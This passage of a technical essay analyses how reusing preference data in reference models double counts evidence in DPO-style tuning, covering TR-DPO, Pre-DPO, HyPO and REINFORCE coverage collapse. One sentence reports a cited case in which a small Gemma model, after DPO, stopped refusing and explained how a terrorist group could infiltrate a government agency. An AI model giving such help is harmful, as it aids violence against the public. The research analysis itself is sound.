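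The same contrast appears in the real data. Ignatiadis and Kankanala compared a tract in Richmond, California, with one in Englewood, New Jersey, on the chance that a Black child from a low-income family reaches the top fifth. CLOSE gave odds of 128 to 1 that the Richmond tract has the higher true value, while the fully Bayesian analysis gave 12 to 1. The prior came from 10,056 tracts, so a tract's influence on its own prior is unlikely to explain much of the difference. Most of it probably comes from treating the shared prior as certain.

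### What happens as data accumulate

One might expect more data to solve the problem eventually. Petrone, Rousseau and Scricciolo (2012), in *Bayes and empirical Bayes*, consider a single unknown θ and a growing number of observations. The analyst chooses a family of priors with adjustable settings and picks the settings that make the data most probable. The paper examines whether the resulting posterior eventually agrees with that of a Bayesian who chose a prior in advance.

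Their simplest example has n observations with error variance s² and a normal prior with mean m and variance τ². If the analyst fixes τ² and estimates only m, the fitted m is the average of the observations, and the posterior variance is

1 / ( 1/τ² + n/s² ).

The data-dependent prior adds a fixed amount, 1/τ², to the precision, while the data add n/s². As n grows, the prior's contribution becomes negligible and the two posteriors converge.

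When the analyst instead fixes m at a value other than the true one and estimates τ², the probability that the posteriors agree approaches 1 as n grows. If m equals the true value, the estimate of τ² is zero about 68% of the time, however large n is, and the posterior is then a single point. If the analyst estimates both m and τ², the prior always collapses to a point at the average of the observations, as it did for the single school.

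If there is a finite upper limit on the probability density that priors in the family can place on the true value, then under some regularity conditions the empirical Bayes posterior converges to the posterior from any ordinary smooth prior that doesn't exclude the truth. The fitted settings also approach those that give the true value the highest density. If there is no limit, because the family contains ever narrower priors around the true value, the posteriors may not agree. Petrone and colleagues therefore advise against estimating the scale of a prior by empirical Bayes unless the analyst wants strong shrinkage.

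Even the collapsed posterior is usually centered near the true value, because the average of the observations approaches it. The disagreement is about how certain to be. Rousseau and Szabo (2015), in *Asymptotic behaviour of the empirical Bayes posteriors*, found something similar for models with very many or infinitely many parameters. Under their conditions, empirical and fully Bayesian posteriors approach the truth at the same rate, but the paper leaves open whether the two distributions become the same.

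More data doesn't reduce the relative error from plain double counting. If the prior is the posterior from the same n observations, its precision grows as fast as the data's, so the interval is too short by a factor of √2 whether there are ten observations or ten million. Likewise, collecting more preference pairs doesn't reduce the problem if developers also fit the reference model to all of them.

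### Berger's objection

Some analysts use the data more casually, by looking at where the likelihood is high and then choosing a somewhat wider prior centered on the same region. James Berger, whom Holcblat and Grønneberg cite on priors that depend on the data, calls this "a quite problematic double use of the data" in *The case for objective Bayesian analysis* (2006). He adds that the answer can depend heavily on the width the analyst happens to choose.

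Cousins (2009), in *Comment on "Bayesian Analysis of Pentaquark Signals from CLAS Data"*, quotes this passage to criticize a search for the pentaquark, a particle made of five quarks. The physicists fitted their model to the data, then gave each parameter a uniform prior that extended 50% to either side of its fitted value. The model with the particle had three more parameters than the model without it. Using 25% instead of 75% would make the prior for these three parameters 3³ = 27 times denser and change the ratio of evidence between the two models by the same factor.

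For a single measurement, the harm from centering the prior on the measurement depends on the prior's width. If the prior's standard deviation is three times that of the measurement error, the coverage of a 95% interval falls only to about 94%. If the two standard deviations are equal, coverage falls to 83%, the same as when the measurement is counted twice. Berger accepts such methods for exploring data, but doesn't regard them as formal Bayesian analysis and says that they need to be validated in some other way.

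Empirical Bayes with many groups largely resolves both of Berger's concerns, because the other groups determine the prior's center and the data determine its width. His objection still applies when a group's own data determine the center of its prior.

### Raters and tasks as groups

To apply these conditions to preference tuning, one first has to decide what the groups are. Each group needs its own unknown quantity and some data about it, and the groups must be similar enough that data from one helps estimate the quantity in another.

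Empirical Bayes suits raters well, because each has their own preferences and usually judges many pairs. InstructGPT's roughly 40 contractors compared outputs on 33,000 prompts, or about 800 each if they divided the work evenly. To predict one rater's choices, an analyst can estimate the distribution of preferences across all 40 and update it with that rater's verdicts. This uses the rater's verdicts twice, but they make up only about a fortieth of the data behind the prior. The prior helps most when a rater has judged only a few pairs, since an analyst could learn a lot about a rater's preferences from 800 prompts alone.

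Shrinkage works better for typical raters than for unusual ones. Hoff points out that a 95% empirical Bayes interval reaches its stated coverage only on average across groups. In his example, the true means vary about as much as the measurement errors, and his formula gives coverage of about 99% for a group at the overall average but only about 41% for a group three standard deviations away. A rater with minority tastes is like the second group, because the prior pulls the estimate of their preferences towards the majority's. Collecting more verdicts from that rater would help, but adding more raters wouldn't.

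Hoff and Yu's alternative estimates each group's prior from the other groups and uses it only to decide where to place the interval, so coverage is exactly 95% for every group. For household radon levels, these intervals were narrower than ordinary ones in 77 of the 82 Minnesota counties studied. The method assumes normally distributed data within each group, so it would need adapting for verdicts between two responses.

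Tasks such as summarization, coding and dialogue could also serve as groups. There are usually few of them, as with the eight schools, so it is hard to estimate how much they differ, and one task can dominate the prior. But each task normally has plenty of data, so the prior matters less. With so few groups, it is also practical to train a separate reference model for each task on data from the others.

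### Prompts as groups

Preference datasets grow mainly by adding prompts, so prompts are the natural groups in ordinary preference tuning. For each prompt, the unknown is how strongly people prefer one response to the other, and the data are usually a single judgment.

One verdict per prompt is enough to estimate the average preference but not how much preferences vary between prompts. Suppose 80% of verdicts favor the more formal of two responses. It could be that 80% of people prefer the formal response on every prompt, or that everyone prefers it on 80% of prompts and nobody does on the rest. Both cases produce the same mixture of single verdicts, but each prompt's estimate should be shrunk all the way to the average in the first case and not at all in the second. In the schools example, the analyst knew the size of the errors and could subtract s². Here an analyst would need several people's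 verdicts on the same pair, or an assumption about which prompts are alike.

Training a reference model to imitate the winning responses involves no explicit subtraction of this kind. It raises the probability of a winner in the same way whether nearly everyone or only about half of people would have chosen it. What the model learns depends on how far it generalizes. If it learns only patterns that recur across thousands of prompts, the noise in individual verdicts mostly averages out, and each prompt has little influence on its own prior.

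But a normal prior has only two parameters, however many schools there are, whereas a large network can memorize individual responses. When it does, the prior for a prompt comes from the verdict on that same prompt, as when a prior is estimated from a single school. Small models, short training and early stopping should all reduce this problem, but experiments are needed to measure by how much.

Developers could check by training the reference model with and without some of the prompts and comparing how strongly each version favors the winners on those prompts. They would have to leave out whole prompts, because one ranking supplies many related pairs. Chen and colleagues took a similar precaution by keeping only one randomly chosen z-score from each medical abstract.

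Passing this check isn't enough, because empirical Bayes combines the prior with a group's own result, while preference tuning combines the reference model with a reward fitted to all the prompts. Suppose that for each of 10,000 prompts, 80% of people prefer the formal response, and one labeler judges each pair. A reference model that imitates the winners will favor the formal response by about 4 to 1. Removing any one prompt would barely change this, so the model passes the check. But the reward model learns the same shared preference from the same judgments, as a reward gap of log 4. With β = 1, the tuned policy then favors the formal response by 16 to 1.

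An empirical Bayes analyst who knew that the prompts were alike would use their shared pattern as the prior. The analyst's estimate would stay at 80%, or 4 to 1, because a single verdict on one prompt would be no reason to change it. DPO instead fits the full gap again, as it does after any reference reset, and the reused verdicts repeat the same sampling errors.

This difference also matters when developers tune a shared reference model to one rater's preference pairs. Any taste the rater shares with everyone else then enters through both the reference model and the reward. Borrowing strength in the empirical Bayes sense requires a prior over the rater's rewards, like the one that *The Missing Coefficients* updates with a user's comparisons.

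A reference model fitted across prompts can still fill gaps in the feedback. If few of the preference pairs concern legal questions, for example, the reward model may give most legal answers similar scores. The policy will then follow what the reference model learned from other prompts, such as a habit of answering the question before adding qualifications. If the reward model has also learned to favor that habit, and does so when scoring legal answers, tuning strengthens the habit a second time.

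## Reference models fitted to the same preference data

Developers often fit the reference model to the same pairs they later use for preference tuning. The simplest way is to fine-tune on the winning responses before running DPO. Some developers also replace the reference with the partly tuned policy during training, or run DPO once and use the result as the reference for a second run. Researchers mostly report gains from these methods, and an argument against double counting has to explain these gains.

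### Fine-tuning on the winning responses first

Rafailov and colleagues advised training a reference on the winning responses first when using public datasets, and this is now common. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, did this with Pythia, a family of open base models. For Reddit TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts, they fine-tuned on 41,947 distinct preferred summaries and then ran DPO on 73,396 pairs. Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, fine-tuned on 10,000 winning responses from a dialogue dataset and ran DPO on 12,000 pairs from the same dataset. Other pipelines use separate datasets, with UltraChat, a set of conversations without preference judgements, for SFT and UltraFeedback, a set of preference pairs, for DPO.

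Fine-tuning on the winners lets the labelers' verdicts shape the reference model, even though it doesn't use the losing texts, because the verdicts decide which texts win. If 80 of 100 labelers prefer response A to response B, a model that imitates the winners exactly favors A by 4 to 1. DPO at β = 1 then raises this to 16 to 1, as a reference reset would.

Most DPO runs use a much smaller β. At β = 0.1, DPO multiplies the odds by 4¹⁰, or about a million, and fine-tuning on the winners raises the exponent only from 10 to 11. A developer could offset the double counting by raising β from 0.1 to about 0.11. In this idealized case, the choice of β matters far more than whether the verdicts are counted once or twice.

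The conclusion changes if the model memorizes individual texts. If a winner has 200 tokens and fine-tuning raises each token's probability by 5% while leaving the loser's probability unchanged, the winner's odds over the loser grow by a factor of about 17,000. This is close to the factor of 22,000 that corresponds to an implied preference of 73% in DPO at β = 0.1. A reference model that has memorized the winners even slightly can therefore contribute about as much as DPO does.

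### Why winning responses can lose probability

If the reference model already matches the distribution of winning responses, DPO can't raise their average log-probability. Suppose 60% of the winners for a prompt are response A and 40% are response B, and the reference gives them those probabilities. A policy that raises A to 70% must lower B to 30% or less. The average of log(π/π_ref) over the winners is then at most 0.6 × log(0.7/0.6) + 0.4 × log(0.3/0.4), or about −0.02.

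Any change from the reference makes the average of log(π/π_ref) over the winners negative, because this average equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is zero only when the two models agree. The winners' average implicit reward is β times this quantity, so it starts at zero and cannot rise above it. With one pair per prompt, a reference that has fully memorized the winner already gives it a probability of 1, so training cannot raise that probability.

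*From r to Q∗* (2024) uses this argument to explain why winners often become less likely during DPO. When SFT preceded DPO in its experiments, the implicit rewards of both winners and losers declined, although the gap between them widened. Without SFT, the average implicit reward showed little trend and the winners' implicit rewards stayed above zero. The paper concludes that fitting the reference to the winners makes DPO move probability from all the responses in the data to extrapolated ones, which could cause overfitting.

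The proof needs an exact match between the reference and the winners. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) points out that SFT on the winners may not produce one, because a network does not necessarily reproduce the empirical distribution of its training texts. It also finds that the change in likelihood depends on the model's capacity, its starting point, and the size and composition of the dataset. For a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, the probabilities of both winners and losers fell throughout training.

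The winner's probability can also fall for reasons other than a match with the winners. *DPO-Shift* (2025) compared models before and after DPO on test pairs and found a sharp drop in probability for both winners and losers. Memorized training texts can't explain this drop, because the test pairs were not in the training data. A more general reason is that the DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the two responses' probabilities. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) illustrates the loss with a reference that gives the winner a probability of 0.4 and the loser 0.1. From there, a policy can reach odds of 20 to 1 by moving these probabilities to 0.45 and 0.0225, or to 0.2 and 0.01. The loss is the same in both cases, but in the second the winner's probability has halved and the total probability of all other responses has grown from 0.5 to 0.79.

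Researchers now call this likelihood displacement and disagree about its cause. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites work linking it to pairs whose two responses are similar by the model's own measures. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes it to the implicit reward not being normalized, and adds a term that conserves the pair's total probability. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes a "squeezing" effect, in which probability collects on outputs the model was already confident about while the probabilities of the winning and losing responses both fall.

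A drop in the winners' probability is therefore weak evidence of double counting. The drop isn't always a mistake, since a winner is only the better of two responses and may still have a low reward. It does harm when the probability moves to worse responses. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* recounts a case in which a small Gemma model at first refused to explain how a terrorist organization could infiltrate a government agency, but complied after DPO had moved probability away from refusals.

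### TR-DPO and the curvature argument

Gorbatovski and colleagues wanted to stop this leak of probability to responses outside the data. Their method, TR-DPO, replaces the reference while training is under way. ("TR" stands for trust region, a term for optimization methods that limit each step to a neighborhood of the current point.) A hard reset copies the policy's weights into the reference every τ steps. A soft reset comes after every step and blends the two sets of weights:

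new reference = α × policy + (1 − α) × old reference.

With α = 0, this is ordinary DPO. With α = 0.6, a common setting in the paper's experiments, the reference lags the policy by less than one step on average, so the objective hardly limits how far the policy can move overall.

Their argument for resets concerns the shape of the loss. Let g be the implied reward gap between winner and loser, which starts at zero. The size of a pair's update is proportional to σ(−g). The second derivative of the loss, or its curvature, has one term proportional to σ(−g) and another proportional to σ(−g)(1 − σ(−g)). These factors are 0.5 and 0.25 at g = 0, but both are below 0.05 at g = 3, where the loss is nearly flat. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that if winners and losers both start to lose probability, this flatness makes the decline hard to reverse. A hard reset returns g to zero and restores the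 curvature.

They offer this as a hypothesis. Flatness could explain why training fails to recover, but not why the winners lost probability in the first place. The argument also fits IPO badly. Their derivation shows that one of the two terms in IPO's curvature doesn't inherently shrink during training, yet IPO gained more from resets than DPO did in their main benchmark.

After the reference is reset to the current policy, both DPO and IPO compute the loss as if the policy had learned nothing about any pair. In DPO, each pair's weight returns to 0.5. IPO aims for a fixed shift of 1/(2β) from the reference, so each reset moves the target by that amount again, and IPO's built-in limit no longer holds.

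Gorbatovski and colleagues also tested the idea on a toy problem with nine possible sequences and a single preference pair. They first fine-tuned a tiny network on three sequences, including both members of the pair, and then trained on the pair for 200 epochs. Under ordinary DPO, some probability moved to sequences outside the pair. With resets, the winner gained probability and the outside sequences lost it, on average over 100 runs. The K-reset formula does not apply to this extreme case of reuse. With only one preference, the optimal reward gap is infinite even without resets, so there is no finite optimum for resets to sharpen. Resets only change how fast the policy moves and what path it takes.

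### What TR-DPO gained

In the main comparisons on Pythia, GPT-4 judged outputs for 500 test prompts. On TL;DR, the 6.9-billion-parameter TR-DPO model with hard resets every 512 steps won 49.4% of comparisons with ordinary DPO and lost 41.0%. With 500 prompts, the 95% margin of error on that 8.4-point difference is about 8 points. With soft resets, the same model won 40.0% and lost 47.8%. Across three model sizes, two datasets and both kinds of reset, TR-DPO won more often than DPO in eight of twelve settings.

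Under the published settings, the hard reset also has little time to affect training. One pass through 73,396 pairs in batches of 128 takes about 573 steps, so a run with a reset at step 512 is the same as ordinary DPO for almost nine-tenths of training. By that step, the linearly declining learning rate should be down to about an eighth of its peak. If these settings applied to the 8.4-point result, chance probably explains much of it.

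The evidence from Llama 3, Meta's open model family, is stronger. Gorbatovski and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter base model on UltraChat and ran DPO on UltraFeedback. They evaluated the results on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed GPT-4 model. On AlpacaEval 2, the win rate, corrected for the judge's bias towards long answers, rose from 18.2% with DPO to 27.7% with hard resets every 32 steps. On Arena-Hard, it rose from 15.9% to 20.2%, or to 21.3% with soft resets. The standard error of an AlpacaEval score was about 0.8 points, so chance in the judging can't account for the 9.5-point gain on that benchmark.

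They took the DPO scores from an earlier paper instead of training that baseline themselves, which could have exaggerated TR-DPO's advantage. But Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) later tested both methods in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* and found a similar advantage for the Llama 3 base model, with TR-DPO scoring 31.8% on AlpacaEval 2 and DPO 24.3%. For two Mistral models, the gain was only one to three points on either benchmark.

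The best frequency of resets differed sharply between the two settings. On Llama 3, a reset every 32 steps, or about 14 in all, worked better than less frequent resets. On Pythia with Anthropic's dialogue dataset, the policy lost to ordinary DPO by 51.0% to 29.6% with a reset every 64 steps, or about 19 in all, but beat it with resets every 512 or 1,024 steps. The Pythia reference had already learned from the winning responses in the same dataset, whereas the Llama 3 reference had learned from separate conversations. Double counting would produce this pattern, since a reference that already contains the preferences leaves less room for further sharpening. The models, datasets and number of steps also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

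In these experiments, TR-DPO trained for one epoch, so DPO used each pair only once and the pairs after a reset were new to it. Each reset still added a further tilt, but the sampling errors in the later pairs were largely new. The only direct reuse was in the Pythia runs, where the winners were also used for fine-tuning.

### Quality at equal divergence

More resets and a smaller β both let the policy move further from the original SFT model. To separate their effects, Gorbatovski and colleagues trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with several values of β, with and without resets, and measured each policy's KL divergence from that model. GPT-4 rated the answers to 150 provocative prompts for qualities such as coherence, helpfulness and harmlessness. The methods scored about the same at small divergences, but policies trained with resets kept improving at divergences where the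 ratings for ordinary DPO had begun to fall, and they reached a higher peak.

Gorbatovski and colleagues describe this as less overoptimization, their term for a loss of quality as the policy moves away from the reference. They also report that the policies with resets scored higher at the same level of diversity and preserved more of the probability of both winning and losing texts.

To reach the same divergence, they used β = 0.03 with resets and β = 0.01 without. Resetting every 512 steps gave two resets, and so three rounds. By the K-reset formula, three rounds at β = 0.03 have the same optimum as one at β = 0.01. The agreement may be a coincidence, because probably none of the rounds reached its optimum. But it is consistent with Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, in which resets and a smaller β led to similar targets and training with resets gave better results.

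The gains appear mainly in a language model judge's preferences. On MixEval, a broad set of knowledge and reasoning tests, the Llama 3 base model averaged 71.2 after DPO, 71.1 with soft resets and 71.3 with hard resets. Gorbatovski and colleagues themselves question whether GPT-4 is suitable for automatically evaluating alignment methods.

### Pre-DPO

A method that reuses every pair gives a more direct test. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, train on the same preference dataset twice, in four steps:

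1. Take the SFT model as the reference, or use none if the first method doesn't need one.
2. Tune the SFT model on the preference pairs with DPO, or with SimPO, a similar method that has no reference model.
3. Make the tuned model the new reference, which they call the guiding reference.
4. Return to the original SFT model and tune it with DPO on the same pairs, against the guiding reference.

Pre-DPO differs from an ordinary reset in its last step, where the policy starts over and only the reference retains the training from the first pass.

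Part of the motivation for fitting the reference to the preference data is a worry that the usual reference limits the policy. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) notes that a policy can rank two responses correctly by implicit reward and still be more likely to write the worse one. An SFT reference can then cap performance, even though DPO is meant to improve on the SFT model.

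Pan and colleagues explain the benefit through the weight that DPO gives each pair:

λ = σ( β × [ reference's log-odds for the winner − policy's log-odds for the winner ] ).

When the policy and reference start out identical, the weight λ is 0.5 for every pair. With a guiding reference, λ varies between pairs from the start. At β = 0.05, a pair starts with a weight of 0.73 if the first pass raised the winner's log-odds by 20, and 0.27 if it lowered them by 20. The second pass therefore concentrates on pairs that the first pass learned.

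Whether this helps depends on what the first pass learned. If it learned only patterns that recur across many pairs, a mistaken verdict will tend to conflict with them and get a low weight, so the guiding reference filters out noise. If it memorized individual verdicts, the mistaken ones get high weights too, and the second pass repeats the errors. Pan and colleagues train for one epoch per pass, which makes memorization less likely.

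In tests on models from the Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 families, with DPO or SimPO as the first pass, Pre-DPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 2.5 points on average and the Arena-Hard win rate by 2.6. Only one of the sixteen scores on these two measures fell, from 33.1% to 32.6% on Arena-Hard.

Two epochs of DPO use each preference pair twice, as Pre-DPO does, but give lower win rates. For the Llama 3.2 base model, the length-controlled win rate was 10.5% after one epoch of DPO, 11.0% after two and 12.5% with Pre-DPO. For the instruction-tuned version, the figures were 36.3%, 35.2% and 39.3%. The change of reference therefore matters more than the number of times training uses the data. This agrees with the mathematics, since repeating the pairs doesn't move the minimum of the DPO loss but changing the reference does.

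### The combined β of two passes

At the ideal optimum, it doesn't matter that the policy restarts from the SFT model, because the optimum depends only on the reference and the data. The inverses of β therefore add, as they do with reference resets, and two passes with β₁ and β₂ are equivalent to one pass with

β = 1 / ( 1/β₁ + 1/β₂ ).

The table applies this to the best settings Pan and colleagues list for DPO followed by Pre-DPO, assuming they used the best DPO model as the guiding reference.

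| Starting model | β in first pass | β in second pass | Equivalent single β | Win rate after DPO | Win rate after Pre-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, base | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.0045 | 10.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, instruction-tuned | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 36.3% | 39.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 0.005 | 0.2 | 0.0049 | 24.8% | 27.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0083 | 52.2% | 53.3% |

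For the instruction-tuned Llama model, two passes at β = 0.05 act like one at β = 0.025. Pan and colleagues searched 0.005, 0.01, 0.05 and four larger values, but not 0.025. Ordinary DPO at that setting might have done as well as Pre-DPO. If so, the second pass would be a compute-heavy way of choosing a better β.

This explanation works less well for the other three models, where the first pass dominates and the second lowers the equivalent β by only 2% to 17%, which seems unlikely to add one to three points. But for both base models, the best β for DPO was the smallest value searched, so an even smaller one could have been better.

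The formula also assumes that each pass reaches its optimum, which one epoch at a low learning rate doesn't. Pan and colleagues' measurements support this. After training, they calculated λ on the training pairs and found higher average values for Pre-DPO than for DPO. Both passes used β = 0.05 for the instruction-tuned Llama model, so at the optimum both policies would show the same reward gaps relative to their own references, and the λ values would match. The higher values mean that the second policy moved less far beyond the guiding reference than the first had moved beyond the SFT model, so the real sharpening was smaller than the formula predicts.

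Pre-DPO's gain may come mostly from faster or better-directed learning within a single epoch. For the instruction-tuned Llama model, the second pass also used a higher learning rate, 10⁻⁶ instead of 6 × 10⁻⁷, selected by the search. A fair test would run ordinary DPO over a finer range of β values and compare the policies at equal divergence from the SFT model, as Gorbatovski and colleagues did.

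### The split-data test

Pan and colleagues also ran an experiment close to the one missing from Ackermann and colleagues' work. They kept the number of passes the same and changed only whether the second pass reused the data. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on UltraChat and randomly split UltraFeedback into halves A and B. They made one guiding reference from each half, then trained on each half with each reference. The table gives the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

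| Pairs used for training | SFT reference | Reference trained on the same half | Reference trained on the other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half A | 11.6% | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| Half B | 13.9% | 14.1% | 13.8% |

The reference trained on the same half of the data as the policy did better both times, by 1.0 and 0.3 points. Under the double-counting argument, the reference from the other half should have done better, because its sampling errors are independent and the two halves together contain twice as many verdicts. Pan and colleagues conclude that guiding references work better on data they were trained on, because they hold more accurate information about how the policy can improve on those pairs.

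The differences are too small to support either view. Gorbatovski and colleagues' standard errors for AlpacaEval scores in this range were 0.7 to 0.8 points, so evaluation noise alone can easily make two scores differ by a point. Training adds more variation. Ordinary DPO scored 11.6% on half A and 13.9% on half B, although the halves came from a random split of one dataset. That 2.3-point gap is as large as the biggest gain in the table. Pan and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars. Their result makes a large loss of win rate from reuse unlikely in this setting, but it can't rule out a small loss or establish a small benefit.

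A win rate would also fail to detect overconfidence, the main harm that double counting causes in statistics. Suppose 80% of people prefer A to B, and a benchmark compares the policy's response with B every time, counting ties as half a win. A policy that writes A 80% of the time has an expected win rate of 74%. Counting the preferences again raises the odds of writing A from 4:1 to 16:1, which raises the win rate to 78%. A policy that always writes A gets 80%. The win rate keeps rising as the policy sharpens, although nobody has learned more about what people prefer. If sampling errors had led the developers to favor B, sharpening would lower the score, so a benchmark can detect that a policy favors the wrong response but not that it favors the right one too strongly.

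### Conditional references

Pre-DPO is meant to provide a better reference, whereas Yuan and colleagues keep the reference and ignore it on some pairs. They address a problem they call premature satisfaction. Suppose β = 1 and the reference's log-odds for the winner are −3, so it strongly favors the loser. Once the policy's log-odds reach −1, they have improved by 2, and DPO reduces the pair's weight to 0.12. The policy is still more likely to write the loser, but training has largely stopped correcting it.

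Their method, HyPO, replaces the reference's log-odds with zero whenever they are negative. In the example the weight becomes σ(1), or 0.73. When the reference favors the winner, HyPO is the same as DPO.

HyPO treats the prior oddly, because it discards the prior only where the prior disagrees with the data. In the example of the 100 labelers, with β = 1 and a reference that favors B by 9 to 1, DPO gives a policy that still favors B, by 9 to 4. HyPO's loss is lowest when the policy favors A by about 3 to 1, close to the 4 to 1 that the verdicts alone would give. If the reference has instead been trained on the winners and favors A by 4 to 1, DPO gives 16 to 1 and HyPO about 13 to 1. HyPO therefore nearly removes a prior that opposes the majority but keeps most of one that already reflects the majority's verdicts.

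In tests on Llama 3 and Mistral models, HyPO scored higher than DPO on both AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard in every setting. The full method also adds a fixed margin and uses a reference model already tuned with SimPO. On AlpacaEval 2, HyPO beat DPO for Llama 3 by an average of 8.9 points with both additions and 4.7 points without them. Ignoring the reference on selected pairs therefore accounts for about half of the gain, and most of the rest comes from the tuned reference.

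Yuan and colleagues also measured how often reference models give the rejected response a higher total probability than the preferred one. Even the SimPO-tuned model did so on about 45% of the UltraFeedback training pairs. Long responses have low total probabilities whatever their quality, so this figure doesn't necessarily mean that the model had learned little from the feedback. To measure how much feedback a reference contains, one would have to compare its log-odds with those of the model before it learned from the pairs.

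They acknowledge that HyPO may amplify errors in the preference labels. When a label is wrong and the reference model correctly disagrees with it, HyPO pushes harder than DPO would towards the response wrongly marked as better.

### Evolving references

Fu and Xue examined how such errors develop when the reference changes between rounds. They ran three rounds of DPO on a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. The first round used pairs that people had judged. For each later round, the latest policy became the reference and generated new responses, which a large reward model scored to form new pairs. In every round, Fu and Xue reversed a share of the verdicts at random. The table shows how often a GPT model preferred the outputs to those of the SFT model.

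| Share of verdicts reversed | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3 with merged references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% | 70.8% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% | 58.9% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 46.7% | 42.8% | 46.4% |

With clean verdicts, the policy improved in every round. With 10% or 30% of verdicts reversed, it got worse in the third round. Fu and Xue attribute this to errors that carry over from each reference to the next. At 70%, most verdicts are wrong, so every round moves the policy in the wrong direction, and resetting the reference makes these moves add up. At 10%, the verdicts are still right on average and the simple formula predicts continued improvement, so the decline must have another cause, such as the policy having moved too far for its training to remain reliable. This decline isn't double counting in the strict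 sense, because each round had its own responses and newly drawn reversals.

The last column shows their remedy, which is to make the next reference a weighted average of the parameters of all the policies so far. They choose the weights by fitting the merged model to preference pairs, so this reference also depends on the feedback. But the fit adjusts only one number per past policy, so it has little capacity to memorize individual verdicts. As with a normal prior estimated from many schools, the danger of fitting the prior to the data depends heavily on how flexible the prior is. Averaging also mixes earlier models back in, which limits how far the reference can move in one round.

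In *ATLAS*, Jeon, Sullivan and colleagues (2026) instead set conditions for each replacement of the reference model. They train a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to write programs for tasks such as planning short routes and packing items into bins. An evaluator runs and scores the programs, and the higher-scoring program in each pair is treated as preferred. A candidate policy becomes the new reference only if it improves the average score by a set amount and its estimated KL divergence from the old reference stays within a set limit. This restricts how much the reference can change in each replacement, but not in total over many replacements.

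They compared this procedure with a fixed-reference baseline over ten runs with different random seeds. The adaptive version cut the error on a physics task from 0.0018 to 0.00035 and improved the packing score by about 1% and the routing score by less than half a percent. It made no difference on a fourth task, a decision problem with drifting rewards. The baseline also kept its other training settings fixed, so the adaptive reference may not account for all of the improvement.

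The system keeps a window of recent pairs, so some pairs can help produce a new reference and then train the policy against it. This is partial double counting, but the verdicts come from running programs and contain much less noise than human judgements. Counting a nearly exact verdict twice still sharpens the policy, but it amplifies little sampling error.

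## Resetting the reference with new samples or new feedback

Pre-DPO trains on the same responses again after the reference changes. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates new responses in each round, so the data before and after a reset are never identical. The rounds can still count the same preferences twice, depending on where the reward comes from. In the table, r is the true reward, e is the sampling error of one fitted reward, and β is the same in every round.

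| Source of the reward | What is new in each round | Total reward after K rounds | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exact check, such as a test of a mathematical answer | Responses | K × r | None |
| One reward model, fitted once to preference pairs | Responses | K × r | K × e |
| A reward fitted to new human judgements each time | Responses and judgements | K × r | √K × e |

The last two rows extend the earlier comparison of two rounds to K rounds, and the last one assumes independent errors.

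### Exact rewards

Suppose a program gives reward 1 to correct answers and 0 to wrong ones, and the reference model is right 10% of the time. With β = 1, one round raises accuracy to 23%, five rounds to 94% and ten rounds to more than 99.9%. The rounds don't amplify sampling error in the reward, because the program gives the same answer the same reward every time. Each round is an optimization step that brings the model closer to the original reference model restricted to correct answers.

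Optimizing a reward can improve a model's accuracy on easy questions at the expense of hard ones, even when the reward is exact. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with a rule-based reward and no penalty. Between steps 250 and 1,000, accuracy rose from 87.0% to 87.9% on the easiest categories but fell from 15.2% to 14.3% on the hardest.

### Coverage collapse with a fixed reference

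If the reward is exact and a smaller β has the same optimum as several resets, it isn't obvious why anyone would bother with resets. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, give a reason that concerns the path of training. They define the response coverage of a policy as

C = E[ 1 / π(optimal responses | x) ],

where the average runs over prompts. For one prompt, this is the expected number of samples needed to see an optimal response, so lower values are better. If a policy finds an optimal response half the time on half the prompts and 1% of the time on the rest, C is (2 + 100)/2, or 51.

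A developer who samples many responses and keeps the best one needs a number of samples roughly proportional to C. Huang and colleagues prove that training a policy from the same base model with REINFORCE can require exponentially more samples. REINFORCE is the basic algorithm on which most reinforcement learning methods for language models build.

REINFORCE changes each response's score (its log-probability before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1) in proportion to its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the policy's average. A common response's score therefore changes faster than that of a rare response with the same reward. Suppose the best response has reward 1 and probability 20%, another has reward 0.9 and probability 70%, and many poor responses with reward 0 share the remaining 10%. The average reward is 0.83. The best response's score rises at a rate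 of 0.2 × 0.17 = 0.034, while the second-best response's score rises at 0.7 × 0.07 = 0.049. After rescaling, the best response has lost probability, even though the average reward has gone up.

Huang and colleagues construct a problem with one prompt in which this kind of loss lasts a long time. The base model gives an optimal response at least one time in six. But before the policy settles within ε of the highest possible reward, its probability of an optimal response falls to a value exponentially small in 1/√ε. The updates then become tiny, and training needs exponentially many steps to recover. The proof uses exact gradients and gives each response its own parameter, so neither noisy samples nor interference between responses can explain the collapse.

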